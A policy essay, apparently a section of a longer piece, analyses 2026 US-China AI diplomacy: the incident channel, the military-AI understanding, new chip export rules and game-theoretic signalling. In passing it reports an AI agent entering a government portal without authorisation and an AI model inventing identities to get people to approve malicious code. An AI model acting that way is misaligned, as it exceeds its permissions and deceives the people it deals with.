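| **New channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated them. Each government therefore clearly knew what the other was announcing, which makes the summit a much better public event than a speech or an essay.

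The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House reported that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The State Council kept writing "AI". Perhaps Xi agreed to the term in conversation to humour his host and Chinese officials never meant to change their documents, or perhaps the White House overstated what he had accepted. Either way, readers of both texts can see that the two governments describe even this small agreement differently.

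The name could also cause confusion. A Chinese analyst who took "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense might conclude that Washington expected such a system soon, or already had one. An "SI incident" could mean a badly behaved chatbot or the escape of a system nobody could stop.

Neither government has made clear which incidents it would report. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House didn't define "incident". Public statements also don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ChinaTechNews describes two recent cases. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it came out that an Anthropic model had invented identities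 and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Neither case involved China, and the September texts don't make clear whether the United States should have reported them.

A channel like this could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. The channel would need a short, fixed procedure for acknowledging alerts to avoid the coordination problem in the electronic mail game.

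Exchanging alerts about AI incidents could also build some trust. An honest alert embarrasses the government that sends it and reveals something about its technology, so a government with a secret project would be reluctant to send many. But this works only if the rules define what must be reported. If both sides had agreed to report every unauthorised break-in by an AI agent, and China later discovered one that the United States had concealed, China would know that the United States had broken its word. Without such a definition, American officials could reply that the case hadn't seemed serious enough.

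### What each leader said

Xi told Trump at the start of the summit that their countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He also wanted the two countries to guard together against malicious use of AI. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

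ChinaTechNews reports that Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance".

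The two governments agreed to talk about AI risks while Trump publicly doubted that the worst of them were real. In the earlier safety-test example, a trusted panel could make it common knowledge that AI was dangerous enough for restraint to be stable, but the summit could not. Chinese officials who think AI might escape human control have little reason to believe that Trump agrees. If he doesn't, he may see a prisoner's dilemma where they see an assurance game.

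Xi's language is more encouraging, but he could say it whether or not he meant it. That month, ABC News reports, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman dialled back development at OpenAI. Slowing down could lose a company customers, which makes it a better signal than a speech. But no agreement let Chinese officials check how much either American company had slowed, and Amodei coupled his announcement with a warning about Chinese companies pulling ahead.

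CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

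### Shenzhen and the understanding on military AI

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent gave a speech in New York on what the United States wanted from the dialogue. He hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that the two countries' interests would "not always coincide". The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

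Sharing test methods could help the two sides see the same danger. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same tests, officials would find it easier to predict what the other side's scientists were telling their leaders. The effect would be larger if the two sides also exchanged results, which Bessent did not promise.

The presidents met on 19 November, and their main public remarks on AI differed much as they had in September. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Relations were otherwise warm. Ng (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

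The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. The agreement he described resembles a November 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it covers any military decision made with AI.

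It is uncertain how much more the understanding covers, because Bessent described it in two ways. One description covered "any" military decision, which would include a drone choosing its target. In the other, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would not restrict drones and would rule out little that a general would want to do. Bessent was also speaking only for the American side. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military AI. China may have thought Xi's general remark covered the point, or may not have wanted to publicise a limit on its armed forces. Or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound like a deal. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that,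 more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Even a clear agreement on this subject would limit only how armies use AI. Both countries could honour it and still race to build more powerful systems. It would also be hard to verify, since an inspector can't easily tell an officer who makes a decision from one who approves whatever the computer suggests. But it could make accidental war less likely, and war is one of the dangers of a race.

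It isn't clear whether the dialogue took place in November as promised. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the talks were still due. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session, though the governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. A missed date would matter little in itself, but announcing that the talks took place would be about the easiest step for two governments that want the world to know they are talking about AI.

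### New chip rules in the same week

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round restrictions on AI chips by renting computing power in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Data centres already selling more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia,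 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of fears that they would end up in China.

According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore behind both the dialogue with China and the new restrictions on China. He saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

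Chip limits could plausibly make American restraint easier. Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that China will hold back, and that at those odds the United States would race without chip limits. If chip limits would leave a racing China unable to keep up half the time, the chance of a serious Chinese challenge falls from 40% to 20%. The United States could then hold back with 80% confidence that it wouldn't face one.

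But the limits also affect what China believes. Suppose Chinese officials see a 70% chance that the United States is a conditional restrainer, which is just enough for them to hold back. Suppose they also think a committed racer would issue this rule 90% of the time and a conditional restrainer 60% of the time. Once the rule is issued, their estimate falls to 61%, so China races even if it wanted joint restraint. American officials can then count only on the 50% chance that China can't keep up, which is too low for them to hold back. With these numbers, the rule would cause the race it was meant to make unnecessary. It would do no such harm if China already expected the United States to race.

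Chip sales have so far provided little evidence about China's plans. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to develop their own chips. A country sprinting to AGI might buy every chip it could get, or it might refuse to depend on a supplier that could cut it off at any time, which this rule gave China a new reason to fear.

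The rule may have an unintended use, because it requires companies that supply large data centres to find out who is using how much computing power, and an agreement to limit training runs would need much the same records. At present, though, American officials are asking what Chinese customers do with their computers, while Chinese inspectors aren't allowed to count chips in the United States.

### What the two governments now know about each other

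The September and November statements do well on the first two of the five questions about public events. Both governments received them, and each knows that the other did, because they agreed on the September wording and sent their presidents to both meetings. The statements do much worse on the next two questions, whether the two sides interpret the words the same way and whether they believe them. The last question, which proposition became common knowledge, has several answers.

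| Proposition | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| **The two governments will discuss AI risks** | Yes | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| **They will warn each other of serious incidents** | Yes, with no definition of an incident | Yes, with no definition of an incident |
| **People should stay in control of AI** | Yes, from Bessent | Yes, from Xi at both meetings |
| **People should take part in military decisions** | Yes, from Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account of the meeting |
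| **Each will hold back if the other does** | No | No |

It is now close to common knowledge that both governments are willing to talk about AI risk. That is an improvement on the two years without official talks, and it should make it harder for hawks on either side to claim that the other side refuses to discuss it.

A government's willingness to talk is weak evidence that it will hold back. A government committed to racing would happily join a dialogue that required no concessions, and might learn something useful about its rival's laboratories. Endorsing human control is also weak evidence of restraint, since a government could argue that it must win the race to ensure that the right humans are in control.

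Neither president followed Jervis's advice to show both that he planned to cooperate and that he expected cooperation in return. Bessent came closest to describing American plans, and he described keeping the lead. Xi asked for coordination but didn't say what China would give up, or whether he thought the United States would give up anything. An official in either capital who was 50% sure of the other side's restraint in August would have had no good reason to be two-thirds sure by December.

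These months can also be seen more hopefully. The Soviet Union and the United States also spent years on modest agreements before each let the other's inspectors watch it destroy missiles. By the end of November, Trump and Xi had met three times in about six months and had put AI on the agenda each time. Officials who keep meeting get to know one another, like the three connected people in Chwe's kite. If either side ever wanted to propose a real limit, it would now have a forum for doing so.

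### What a real offer would look like

An offer of restraint should be conditional and easy to check, such as "We will stay below this limit as long as you do, and here is how you can check."

The limit should also be a number, published with equivalent wording in both languages. The chip rule shows that American officials can write a precise threshold for computing power. A limit on "dangerous AI" would leave each side to decide what the other had agreed to, as the two versions of the military understanding already do.

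Then one side would have to do something that a government committed to racing wouldn't. It might invite the other's inspectors into one of its largest data centres before the agreement took effect. If going first seemed too risky, both could admit inspectors on the same day. Each government would have to expect its own companies to object, and an American president would also have to persuade the rival that the next president would keep the deal.

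Other countries and institutions are trying to help. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain wants to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. A week earlier the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Both proposals face opposition from the United States, which objects to global governance and has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines or common limits. The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China signed it. Outsiders can't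 make the two countries trust each other, but they could draft a text for both to sign and provide inspectors whom neither suspects of spying for the other.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce are likely to be on the agenda. They could also publish a shared definition of an AI incident and a shared sentence on military AI there. Each would show whether the two governments can publicly use the same words about AI and mean the same thing by them, though neither would limit the race.
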